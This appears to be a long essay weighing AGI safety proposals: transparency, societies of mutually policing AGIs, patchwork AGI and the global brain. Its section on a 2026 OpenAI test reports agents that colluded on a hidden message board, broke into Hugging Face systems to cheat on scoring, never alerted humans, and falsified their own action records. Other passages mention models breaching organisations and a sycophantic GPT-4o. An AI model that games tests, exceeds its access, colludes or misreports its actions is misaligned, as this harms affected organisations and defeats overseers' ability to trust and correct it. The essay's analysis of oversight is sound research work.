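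The example does show that outsiders can sometimes detect a danger from a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. This method works best when the system misbehaves in small ways first, and worst with the AI that the Singularity Institute feared, which would behave well until it no longer had to.

In his 2011 article on the AI Nanny, Goertzel cited *The Transparent Society* as compelling evidence that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing, which made the AI Nanny's surveillance network look feasible. But he also assumed that humans would become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters. The two claims are compatible if people can see everything but can't make sense of it fast enough. But then sousveillance by unaided humans would fail for the same reason he thought an AI Nanny was necessary.

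When Goertzel and Brin appeared on the Mindplex podcast in 2024, Brin conceded that humans couldn't process information on the scale that AIs can, and suggested that AIs hold one another accountable. Goertzel thought this would be extremely important during the transition after human-level AGI, when each system would still have ties to human groups with their own interests. He was less sure that it would make sense once superintelligence arrived. On that view, transparency helps people get through a dangerous transition, and its value depends on how long the transition lasts.

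### Being believed

In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a case where recording the powerful worked. New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in 2005. Crespo said a detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

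Crespo's recording mattered because a court would listen to it and people trusted recordings. Goertzel told the podcast that he had warned people at Interpol about deepfakes years earlier, and had proposed that every camera cryptographically mark each picture with the time and place it was taken. He said the technology was ready but manufacturers and media companies hadn't adopted it. Brin's answer to faked images is to have more witnesses. When Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a picture of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport, many people in the crowd had their own photographs to prove him wrong.

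A secret AGI project would have no such crowd. The evidence might be a few internal documents from one employee, which the company could say were forged or taken out of context. Outsiders could check them only with access to the company's systems, which they would need a court or a government to help them get.

Exposing a project can also be dangerous, because rivals who learn that a competitor is close to AGI may cut their own precautions to catch up, as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do when they know one another's capabilities. Hibbard acknowledged in 2017 that many people would object to losing a competitive advantage, but replied that the stakes for humanity were high enough to outweigh that loss. This is a good answer to a company that wants to protect its profits, but it doesn't address the possibility that exposure would make the race more dangerous for everyone.

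The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna offered a partial solution in the discussion *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, but thought that releasing the code of advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if it was buggy or lacked protection against misuse. This resembles the selective openness that Bostrom discussed a year later, though rivals would still learn that the system was possible.

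### Stopping the project

Publicizing a harmful practice doesn't always end it. McCluskey points out in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* that American politicians reward campaign donors with favours such as sugar import quotas, and that this continues even when everyone can read about it, because each voter loses too little to vote differently. A dangerous AGI could harm people far more than a sugar quota does, but before a disaster the probability of that harm is disputed, while the profits and useful products are more certain.

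Someone must also have the authority to act. A reader of Futurismic asked who would enforce reciprocal accountability. If a small group does it, the group may become corrupt, and if everyone shares the job, people may form a mob or wait for somebody else to take the first risk. The reader pointed out that most accusations in the witch hunts came from the victims' neighbours, not from clergy or nobles. An AI researcher with an unpopular but harmless project might reasonably prefer a professional inspector, who could at least be replaced through a legal process.

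Hibbard relies on governments for enforcement, so his plan depends on democratic pressure as well as visibility. He recognised that a complicated industry like AI could capture its regulators, but he thought an informed public could prevent this. His plan is weakest when a government is building the dangerous AGI, because the public would then have to stop the institution it relied on for enforcement, perhaps after that institution had acquired a very powerful new tool.

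Brin suggested that AIs above a certain level register an identity stored in a physical object at a known location. Banks, people and governments could check an AI's identity and reputation before doing business with it. If enough of them refused to deal with unregistered AIs, those AIs would have trouble getting money, chips and electricity, which would put pressure on them to register without police involvement. Brin called the idea very tentative.

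Goertzel liked the principle but preferred a purely cryptographic identity, because armed men could seize a physical one. Brin considered the physical location an advantage, since he wanted to know where a rogue AI's chip was. Goertzel also predicted trouble between countries, because American businesses might refuse Iranian or Russian registrations. A boycott seems most useful against an AI that needs to trade openly. It would do little against a government laboratory with its own computers, or an AI that could steal what it needed or use a human as a front.

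### When the watchers are unequal

Schneier's main objection to Brin is that equal visibility doesn't produce equal power. A police officer who demands someone's identification can use it to search databases, create a police record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification gives the citizen nothing comparable. Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much power new information adds. Suppose a citizen has an exponent of 1 and an agency has an exponent of 2. If each learns 10 units of information about the other, the citizen gains 10 units of power and the agency gains 100.

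An AGI builder could make much more use of disclosed information than its critics could. A company with the world's most capable AI could search millions of public records for its critics' weaknesses, while the critics struggled to understand its technical reports. Complete mutual transparency could therefore worsen the imbalance of power. Schneier proposes forcing governments to be open while protecting the privacy of ordinary people.

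Brin replied that secrecy has the same problem, since the powerful also gain more from keeping secrets. He asked who would decide which people were powerful enough to watch, and expected elites to control the definition and exploit every exception. His best answer is that the weak don't have to watch the strong alone. They can set elites against one another, as when unions challenge managers, or lawyers and regulators challenge corporations. They can also join campaigning organisations that pool their influence and, in Schneier's terms, raise their exponent.

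This reply is strong when several powerful groups have different interests. It suits the AI industry fairly well, because rival companies have the expertise to understand one another's systems and a motive to report misconduct. It would fail if one AGI became more powerful than all the groups that might challenge it, or if the rivals all benefited from keeping quiet about the same danger.

One commenter on Schneier's essay thought he had underestimated how far Brin's transparency would go. Citizens could inspect a log of every search the police officer made, and another log of who had inspected the first. A second commenter answered that officers could still keep a secret list on a piece of paper pinned to a tree in a forest. The first replied that paper doesn't scale, because only a few people can update a short list. Software doesn't have this limitation, so a hidden copy of an AGI would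 be just as capable as the registered one if its owners could find the hardware to run it.

Schneier and Brin disagree less about AI companies than about private citizens. Both want people to be able to scrutinise powerful institutions, and that is enough as long as only a large institution can build AGI. If small groups could build it at home, watching institutions would miss some projects. Catching them all would require monitoring everybody, which would raise the same objections as the AI Nanny's surveillance network.

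### Transparency in 2026

Hibbard had trouble getting the public's attention. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* rejected his 2023 article on making AI on the internet transparent. But his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advocated AI transparency in June 2025.

Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to this step and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised to match it. Such evaluators could help with the two steps the public finds hardest, seeing an unreleased system and understanding it. They would not be practising sousveillance, however, because they are specialists whom the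 company admits, and the public would learn only what they were free to publish. Both commitments are voluntary, so a company could also stop cooperating when the evaluators found something serious.

Disclosure laws make the government the watcher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which they write themselves, and to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The law's protections for certain employees who report catastrophic risks are its closest provision to sousveillance, because they help subordinates expose what their employers are doing. In January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add more rules for developers of the most advanced models.

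Disclosure laws and evaluations can reveal only what somebody has noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, three days after it ended. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to watch its own agents, but it didn't find that they were probably responsible until 20 July. It published its account the following month in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

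The gap between incident and disclosure was longer at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that on 30 July the company disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic may have spent some of that time discovering the breaches rather than deciding whether to reveal them. Either way, the public can't press for a dangerous system to be stopped over an incident they haven't heard about.

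## Many cooperating AGIs

Brin's suggestion that AIs hold one another accountable resembles Goertzel and Pitt's seventh measure, a society of AGIs that would correct any member that went wrong. Nobody would have to prove that any particular AGI was friendly, as long as most behaved well and none became too strong for the rest to restrain.

### Omohundro's social contract

Goertzel and Pitt took the idea from Omohundro's 2009 talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*. He assumed that humans, AIs and human-AI hybrids would live side by side, and that only some of the AIs would be built to cooperate. They would need a social contract, a set of rules that the members enforce themselves. It would have to survive malicious members, accidental runaway growth, collusion and deception, and preserve human rights and property rights.

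Some rules need almost no enforcement. Once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. But a thief gains when everyone else respects property, so most rules need some kind of police. Omohundro thought that every larger group needs a mechanism to make its parts cooperate. His examples included immune systems, which destroy cancers that arise in the body, and courts, which deal with a society's criminals.

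For AIs, he proposed that members monitor one another and act in groups against those who break the rules. The contract should limit the power of any individual and prevent certain kinds of collusion. Those who monitor must also be monitored, and members who fail to punish offenders must be punished themselves.

That last rule matters because policing uses resources that an AGI could otherwise spend on growth. In an invented example, two equal AGIs could each grow by 10 per cent a month, but one spends some of its resources on watching the others and grows by only 9 per cent. After five years, the one that did no policing is about 73 per cent larger. Unless shirkers are penalized, the most responsible members gradually lose influence.

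Omohundro also gave a reason for powerful AIs to want peace. A superintelligence with no rivals would arrange itself compactly to save energy, but one with rivals would make its structure so complicated that those rivals wasted resources trying to sense and predict it. He called this stalemate "Mutually Assured Distraction". It would drain every side's resources, so each would have an incentive to negotiate.

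Weaker AIs might survive in such a world because posing a problem is often easier than solving it, so a weak AI could use a little computation to make itself very hard for a stronger one to predict. This assumes that P does not equal NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The argument applies much less to humans, who can't redesign their bodies to confuse an opponent. A stronger AI might also destroy a weaker one without predicting it in detail, and Omohundro left open whether the side with more matter and energy would win.

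He hoped to support the contract with mathematical proofs, provably limited machines, and source code and goals that an AI could reveal to others. In a talk summary published by Self-Aware Systems, *Science and Technology for a Cooperative Future* (2009), he argued that people could design contracts even for systems not built to be cooperative. But he expected to need AIs to design all this, and he warned in his slides that "we must trust the design AIs!" People would therefore need some trustworthy AIs before they had the society that was supposed to keep AIs trustworthy.

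### A community that can read its members' thoughts

Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AGIs to have roughly similar ethics and roughly equal power, and to be able to inspect much of each other's thinking. This would let an AGI object to another's plan in advance, which it might not be able to do if it could see only the other's actions.

How easily AGIs could follow one another's reasoning depends on how they store knowledge. Goertzel and Pitt's ideal case was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical statements in a standard vocabulary. Any copy of Cyc could follow another's reasoning fairly easily because both would use the same terms. But most AGI researchers doubted that a system like Cyc could reach advanced AGI with a realistic amount of computing power.

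As a compromise, OpenCog stored part of its knowledge as uncertain logical statements that changed with experience, and part as patterns resembling the activity in a neural network. Goertzel and Pitt planned a mechanism called Psynese to translate one OpenCog's thoughts into another's mental language, but they had not built it as of 2012. They expected translation to be difficult because each system would learn many concepts of its own. If one OpenCog had spent years controlling a robot and another had spent years in a video game, some of the first system's ideas might have no short equivalent in the second's mental language.

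The AGIs must understand one another, and they must share ethics to agree about what counts as going wrong. Both requirements favour AGIs that are alike, but the more alike they are, the more likely they are to have the same faults.

Goertzel and Pitt also considered spreading a single OpenCog over many volunteers' computers. They worried that someone might feed it knowledge designed to corrupt it, but took some comfort from Bitcoin and from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs guard against users who take without contributing. Such networks work properly as long as most of their nodes follow the original design, and in a very large network one person is unlikely to control enough nodes to cause trouble. This reasoning is sound only if the nodes are independent. One owner who could cheaply run thousands of AGI copies might control most of the nodes without needing anyone else's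 cooperation.

### Hanson's preference for law

Robin Hanson, an American economist, thought people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison of a future full of vastly more capable robots to a country where one plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights".

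Hanson added the condition that the robots should keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves. A robot that wanted to keep its own property safe would then have a reason to support the law that protected humans. He expected the robots' economy to be so rich that humans with even modest savings could live comfortably, though they would not have a central role.

Hanson's proposal has an advantage over a community based on similar ethics, because his robots could have quite alien values and still pay their debts. If Yudkowsky is right that leaving out one human value can ruin everything, making a whole society of AGIs share our values would be very hard. Hanson's robots could also differ greatly from one another, which would make them less likely to fail in the same way.

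The weak point is the condition that humans and robots live under the same law. European settlers in the Americas enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Robots could just as easily respect each other's property while taking from humans. It would be harder to rob only the humans if both groups owned shares in the same companies, but a sufficiently capable group of robots could probably find a way. Property rights would also do little to help people who own nothing, who were Hibbard's main concern.

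### When the members share a flaw

The safety of a society of AGIs depends heavily on how independent its members are. Suppose a society has ten AGIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming dangerous, and the good ones can restrain the bad ones as long as at least half of the ten remain good. The society fails only if six or more are dangerous at once.

If the failures are independent, the chance of this is the sum, from *k* = 6 to *k* = 10, of C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* AGIs out of ten. This comes to about 0.015 per cent, or one in 6,800, so the society would be much more reliable than any one of its members.

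Now suppose that all ten run the same software, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy dangerous. The chance that all ten fail together is then 10 per cent, about 680 times the chance of a majority failing independently, so the society is no safer than a single AGI. Adding ten more members would make an independent majority failure about 200 times rarer, but would not reduce the danger from the shared flaw.

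Real AGIs would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared risk would outweigh the risk from independent failures. If the members were otherwise independent but had a 1 per cent chance of sharing a fatal flaw, that chance would be almost 70 times the risk that a majority would fail independently. The number of AGIs in a society is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless one also knows how much they have in common, including their designers, training and weaknesses.

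### When one member pulls ahead

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a society of AGIs is "no protection" if one member goes through a hard takeoff while its ethics change. That AGI would soon be much more powerful than the others, which could no longer do anything to preserve their values.

A larger society of AGIs helps only a little. In another invented example, 100 AGIs start with one unit of power each, and one of them repeatedly doubles its power while the others' power stays the same. After *n* doublings it has 2^*n* units, against 99 for all the others combined, so it overtakes them after about 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 99). The others have more than half a year to respond if each doubling takes a month, less than a week if it takes a day, and less than seven hours if it takes an hour. Starting with 1,000 AGIs would delay this by only about 3.3 doublings.

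The example assumes that the others don't grow. If they doubled half as often as the runaway, it would take twice as long to overtake them, and if they grew just as fast, it never would. On the other hand, the example also assumes that they pool all their power perfectly. In practice they would have to notice the problem, agree that it was serious and organise a response. By then the runaway might have done a lot of damage while still less powerful than the others combined.

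Goertzel and Pitt replied that a single member of a largely homogeneous community might find it hard to seize the resources of the others, who could use them to mount something like an immune response. They accepted that the outcome would depend on the speed of the takeoff, and their argument is plausible for a slow one. But homogeneity could also help the attacker, because it would share its neighbours' design, and a security hole that it found in itself would probably exist in all of them.

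### Cooperation against people, and competition between AGIs

A society of AGIs could also keep its members in line and still harm humans. If AGIs can communicate well enough to restrain a rogue, they can also form a cartel. Omohundro wanted to prevent collusion, but his contract relies on the members to enforce it, and members who had all agreed to collude would have no reason to report it. People could try to stay in the enforcement system themselves, though they would find it hard to understand what they saw.

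Goertzel and Pitt mention Mark Waser, who argued that Friendly AI was more or less inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. He cited evolution, human history and the economic benefits of working together. Even if he is right about the trend, agents that cooperate with each other can still harm those outside their group, as soldiers in a well-run army do when they invade another country.

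If the AGIs compete instead, one that lies to customers or skips safety checks may earn more, buy more computers and make more copies of itself. After enough rounds, the least scrupulous AGIs could make up most of the society. This objection is awkward for Goertzel because he had defended the AI Nanny on the grounds that it would have no equal rivals, and the seventh measure would create them.

Omohundro answered that competitors can still benefit from rules. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers and landing slots but can share the cost of developing a new aircraft. If members of a group reliably punish cheating, honesty can be more profitable. But he warned that some social contracts go against every member's preferences. A group can be stuck with a bad rule because each member would suffer for breaking it alone, so a stable society of AGIs is not necessarily a good one.

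### A society that becomes an AGI

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that one might regard a community of AGIs as a single AGI with many parts. They thought the distinction was still somewhat meaningful if the members presented themselves to humans as separate entities. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since examined the reverse case, in which a group is an AGI but none of its members is.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a network of agents that together can do everything a general intelligence can do. It gives the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. A patchwork AGI might eventually emerge if enough agents with different skills can find and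 hire one another. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks, and people might not recognise it at the time.

Goertzel and Pitt see the group as a guard against a dangerous individual, but in a patchwork AGI the group itself may be dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues argue that groups of agents, like corporations, may have goals that differ from those of their members, so checking each agent separately would not be enough. Citing work by Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks, also from 2025, they warn that agents may collude or fail to coordinate. If many agents each contributed a little to the result, it would be hard to hold anyone accountable.

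They also point out that the agents in a group may be copies of one underlying model. Copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, which makes it easier for them to work together but also makes them poor at policing one another.

Their proposed defence has four layers: rules for the market in which agents trade services, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and humans would check outputs before they took effect outside it. Monitors would look for groups that could solve problems beyond any single member's ability, and for tightly connected clusters that might act as the network's core. A related paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), notes that without deliberate barriers, agents will in practice take part in the human economy.

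Tomašev and colleagues expect no single layer to be sufficient. They say the combination would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated, an assumption the society of AGIs also needs. Four independent layers that each missed 10 per cent of dangerous events would together miss only one in 10,000, but if the same trick defeated every layer, four would protect against it no better than one.

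### The Hugging Face incident

Seven months after the DeepMind paper appeared, agents organised themselves on a large scale during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they started looking for ways to pass by cheating.

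Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. These agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

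Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours. One agent later coordinated hundreds of others, and the agents developed rules for claiming tasks and telling one another to stop. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This supports DeepMind's concern about collective abilities, although the group had not achieved its main aim by 13 July.

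Hardly any agent did what Goertzel and Pitt would have wanted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided that it was malicious and stayed out. A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting humans, but none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, while others treated the message board as the authority to report to.

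The agents corrected one another, but mostly to further the group's goals. When one made a confident but mistaken prediction about the computer system, others soon showed that it was wrong. When another hesitated to sacrifice its own chance of passing for an experiment that would help the rest, a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise. In one encouraging exception, an agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulative, though both were still using a computer that agents had broken into.

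The agents also shared an important mistake. After reading the paper that described the test, they came to believe that an automated judge would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI wasn't using one. They could have received a perfect score by submitting answers they had worked out on the first night. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on a problem that didn't exist. This is a fairly harmless case of the shared flaw in the example of ten AGIs. More agents meant more work on the mistaken plan, without anyone discovering the mistake.

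The agents in this incident also often understood messages so compressed that the investigators couldn't see how anyone could follow them without more context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In effect, the agents had some of the mutual legibility that Psynese was supposed to provide, and they used it to collaborate on cheating. They also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. An AGI that relied on such records to inspect other AGIs could be deceived.

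Even the investigation relied on AI agents to check others like them. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Their figures on the agents' motives and ethical doubts are therefore less certain than the count of messages.

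All this is strong evidence against relying on copies of one model to police one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest, if not all, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The presence of a second model didn't produce a group of dissenters. But both models came from the same company, so the incident can't show what a mixture of models from different developers would have done.

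The circumstances also made cooperation unusually attractive. The agents all wanted to pass the same test, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. No agent had the job of watching the others, and none had an obvious way to contact a person. The 90 per cent figure applies only to agents already using the message board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

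A fairer test of Goertzel and Pitt's idea would combine models from several developers, give them different goals and reward some of them for reporting misconduct through a working channel. It would have to measure whether the models failed at different times and for different reasons, since models from different developers may have learned from much the same data. Hanson's version would also require testing whether agents that benefited from shared rules would keep applying them to someone too weak to enforce them.

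## The global brain

Two of Goertzel and Pitt's nine measures would make people, rather than other AGIs, the main influence on a young AGI. One would link the AGI closely to the global brain, and the other would help people with very different views reach agreement there.

Heylighen, whom Goertzel and Pitt cite for the idea, makes a much bolder claim than they do. He thinks that a stand-alone machine is very unlikely to become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from improving the whole network of people and machines. If he is right, a single AGI that escapes human control is not the main thing to worry about. Goertzel and Pitt instead expect a self-improving AGI to become vastly more intelligent than any system in which humans play a significant part. They claim only that a close connection to the network may change how the AGI develops early on, which could be true even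 if Heylighen is wrong.

### Why Heylighen doubted the lone machine

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen replied to Chalmers, who had argued that human-level AI would lead to AI as far above the cleverest humans as humans are above mice, unless something like a catastrophe or a loss of interest prevented it. Heylighen argued that intelligence can't arise in a closed system, because it depends on a rich flow of information between a mind's senses, its movements and the outside world. For example, a child learns what "heavy" means partly by trying to lift things, and a program that only rearranged its own code would never learn what it means.

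According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Heylighen also believes that the distributed intelligence of a society always beats an individual mind. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) gives part of the reason, using a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. A controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the things it controls, so nobody can supervise every detail of a complex system. A hospital's managers check that the rooms are clean and let a cleaning firm decide how to clean them. Soviet planners tried to decide far more from the centre, and couldn't work out how many shoes people needed. This is a good argument against running the world from one office, but it is weaker against an AGI, which could delegate work to thousands of copies of itself.

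The same paper describes how the web could become more intelligent without anyone building an AGI. In the brain, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in quick succession. The web could similarly strengthen the link between two pages whenever somebody reads one soon after the other. To answer a question, a program would start from the most relevant pages and follow the strongest links. In a prototype that Heylighen built with a colleague, the words "building", "work" and "paper" together brought up "office".

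The network would also need a way to identify trustworthy answers. Google's PageRank already did this by giving authority to pages that authoritative pages linked to. Heylighen imagined that people would eventually connect their brains to the network, so that someone could think it was time to go home and a prepaid taxi would arrive.

In *The Singularity*, his reply to Heylighen and other critics, Chalmers argued that AI researchers can simply build in embodiment and culture. They could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its environment. His rough estimate allowed an extra century for this, but he saw no reason to think it impossible. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers pointed out that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, so the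 problem disappears once an AI has such an environment.

Chalmers seems to be right about this. Heylighen shows at most that an AGI needs a world to learn from. The people in that world could still have no control over the AGI. A robot that learned from a million households would be embodied and well connected, but it could still be dangerous.

### If AGIs took over the network

Sotala and Yampolskiy object that an AGI could be distributed too, running on computers all over the world, and could seize control of much of the internet. It could then make up most of the global brain and do things that the rest of it, including the humans, opposed.

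In earlier work, Heylighen expected global integration to make organisations depend on one another more, so that none could easily dominate the others. He also thought that forcing everyone to think alike would be inefficient, because a system copes better with a changing world if its parts make their own decisions and try different strategies. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) adds that global connections create more chances for conflict, but that progress also produces institutions that reduce it. On the Global Brain Institute's site, Heylighen complains that gloomy predictions about superintelligent robots neglect the promises and limitations of self-organisation.

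This answer is reasonable as long as AGIs need people to supply their electricity and repair their machines, but Heylighen's own theory suggests how that need could end. He regards society as a living system because its parts produce one another. People make tools, which help them make more tools and raise more people. Heylighen writes that a part that could produce all its own components would be an independent living system rather than a component of society. AGIs with their own mines, power stations and chip factories would come close to that.

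In a 2011 interview with Heylighen that IEET carried, Goertzel raised the subtler worry that people might feel just as free as before but be less free. Heylighen had said that people would get as much freedom from the global brain as they wanted. Like a search engine, it would offer a ranked list of options, and anyone could take the first or keep scrolling. Goertzel agreed that people's surroundings have always influenced them unconsciously, but thought influence from something well organised that could reflect on what it was doing would be different.

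Heylighen replied that culture already shapes nearly everything people believe, and that the global brain's suggestions would be easier to question because it would keep a record of the information behind them. He conceded that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle. Google and Amazon don't reveal how their rankings work, so it is hard to tell whether someone has paid for a higher position.

Goertzel nevertheless wanted to give the network a centre. IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013) proposes that an AGI could serve as the network's "central conscious theater", making its thinking more unified and more directed towards explicit goals. Heylighen had told Goertzel that he saw no particular need for a central workspace, since billions of people and their computers can work on many difficult problems at once. Heylighen did not fear domination, since every organisation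 would depend on the others, but an AGI at the centre might depend on everyone else much less than they depended on it.

### Learning values from many people

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to learn ethics from a wide variety of people at once. The lessons they planned for OpenCog's game character could take place in many online worlds. They suggested giving more weight to players who seemed socially accepted, which a program might estimate from how often other people came back to talk to them. Social acceptance is hard to measure, as they admitted, and a popular bully would probably score well by this method.

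Researchers could also collect people's values directly, by asking questions, presenting real or invented dilemmas, or analysing how people react to the news on social media. The results would help set the AGI's top goals. As a precedent, Goertzel and Pitt cite the New Zealand Police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki before parliament saw it.

An AGI that learns from everyone also learns from people who want to cause trouble. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist abuse. Connecting an AGI to the network also makes it more capable, since it can search the web and consult specialised databases. Goertzel and Pitt counted this as a benefit, but the AGI gains these abilities whether or not it picks up good values from the network.

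### Coherent blended volition

People disagree about values, so somebody has to combine their views into one set of goals. Under Yudkowsky's plan, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed and more like the people they wished they were. Goertzel's first alternative was coherent aggregated volition, a compact and consistent set of values close to the ones humanity already holds.

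Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference with Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's method would discard the desire because it conflicts with the person Bob wants to be, while Goertzel's would discard it because hardly anyone shares it. Goertzel's reason seems less reliable, because if most people hated Martians, his method might keep the hatred.

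Coherent aggregated volition was renamed coherent blended volition because the word "aggregated" made people think of an average. A blend combines the essential parts of several views into a new whole, and the people who hold those views must agree that it keeps enough of their own.

Suppose half the population wants an AI to obey every instruction and the other half wants it to refuse anything harmful. Averaging their views might produce an AI that refuses half of all harmful requests, which would satisfy neither side. Blending them might produce an AI that obeys without argument in ordinary matters but refuses, and explains why, when somebody else would be seriously hurt. Both sides could accept this if the first mainly wanted an AI that didn't lecture them.

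Goertzel and Pitt preferred blending because people would do the work themselves. Yudkowsky's plan requires a program to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and choosing between the many possible ways to write it would take subtle human judgement. The plan also assumes that the extrapolated wishes will converge, which Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to believe. But people may not accept any blend either. Blending also protects only those who take part. No Martian would be there to object to Bob, and neither animals nor future generations can join a discussion of how an AGI should treat them.

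### From one room to the whole world

Goertzel and Pitt took as their model a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems* and that they credit with helping to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People from opposing sides explore possible futures together in great detail. This builds trust, and the concrete situations draw their attention away from the abstract ideas that divide them. They may also arrive at ideas that none of them would have had alone.

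Kahane's exercise at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, in 1991 and 1992 involved 22 people. Eight billion people would form about 364 million groups of that size. If each group sent one delegate to a second round of groups, and this process repeated, reaching a single blend would take eight rounds. Most people would never meet anyone who had worked on the final version, but they would all have to recognise something essential of their own views in it.

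Online discussion could reach more people, but Goertzel and Pitt had three worries about it:

- The internet makes it easy to spend time with people who share one's interests and opinions, and to avoid everyone else.
- Many sites encourage short and shallow exchanges. Twitter arguments ended with people admitting that 140 characters were not enough, and listeners left comments under rock videos to say that classical music was better.
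- Search engines and recommendation systems show people a comfortable view of the world instead of challenging their beliefs.

The last worry also applies to Heylighen's plan, because he wanted the global brain to recommend things by finding people with similar tastes.

Goertzel and Pitt hoped for new tools that would support long, civil conversations about difficult subjects between people who wouldn't normally meet. An AGI might moderate these conversations. It might also run a large version of the Delphi method, in which a facilitator summarises the opinions of anonymous experts and returns the summary to them for another round. But an AGI moderator would need good judgement about fairness before the discussion that was meant to supply its values had finished. A less capable system supervised by humans would be safer, and researchers have since built such systems.

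### What language models took from the network

Large language models fit part of the proposal. Companies train them on human writing, much of it from the internet, so they learn both human knowledge and how people reason about right and wrong. Many models can search the web, and millions of users can rate their answers.

Heylighen was right that machine intelligence would draw heavily on collective knowledge. However, he thought the network itself could become highly intelligent without sophisticated AI programs, whereas companies used its text to train separate models that they own. Those models became very capable without bodies, which is evidence against the need for direct contact with the physical world. They still had indirect contact with it, because they learned from the writing of people who had bodies.

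Feedback from large numbers of people has turned out to be an unreliable way to teach an AI system morality. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals. The model began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the changes in the update had together weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery. Users reward answers that please them at the time, so a system that learns from their reactions may learn to please them instead of learning what they think is right.

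### Asking the public what an AI should value

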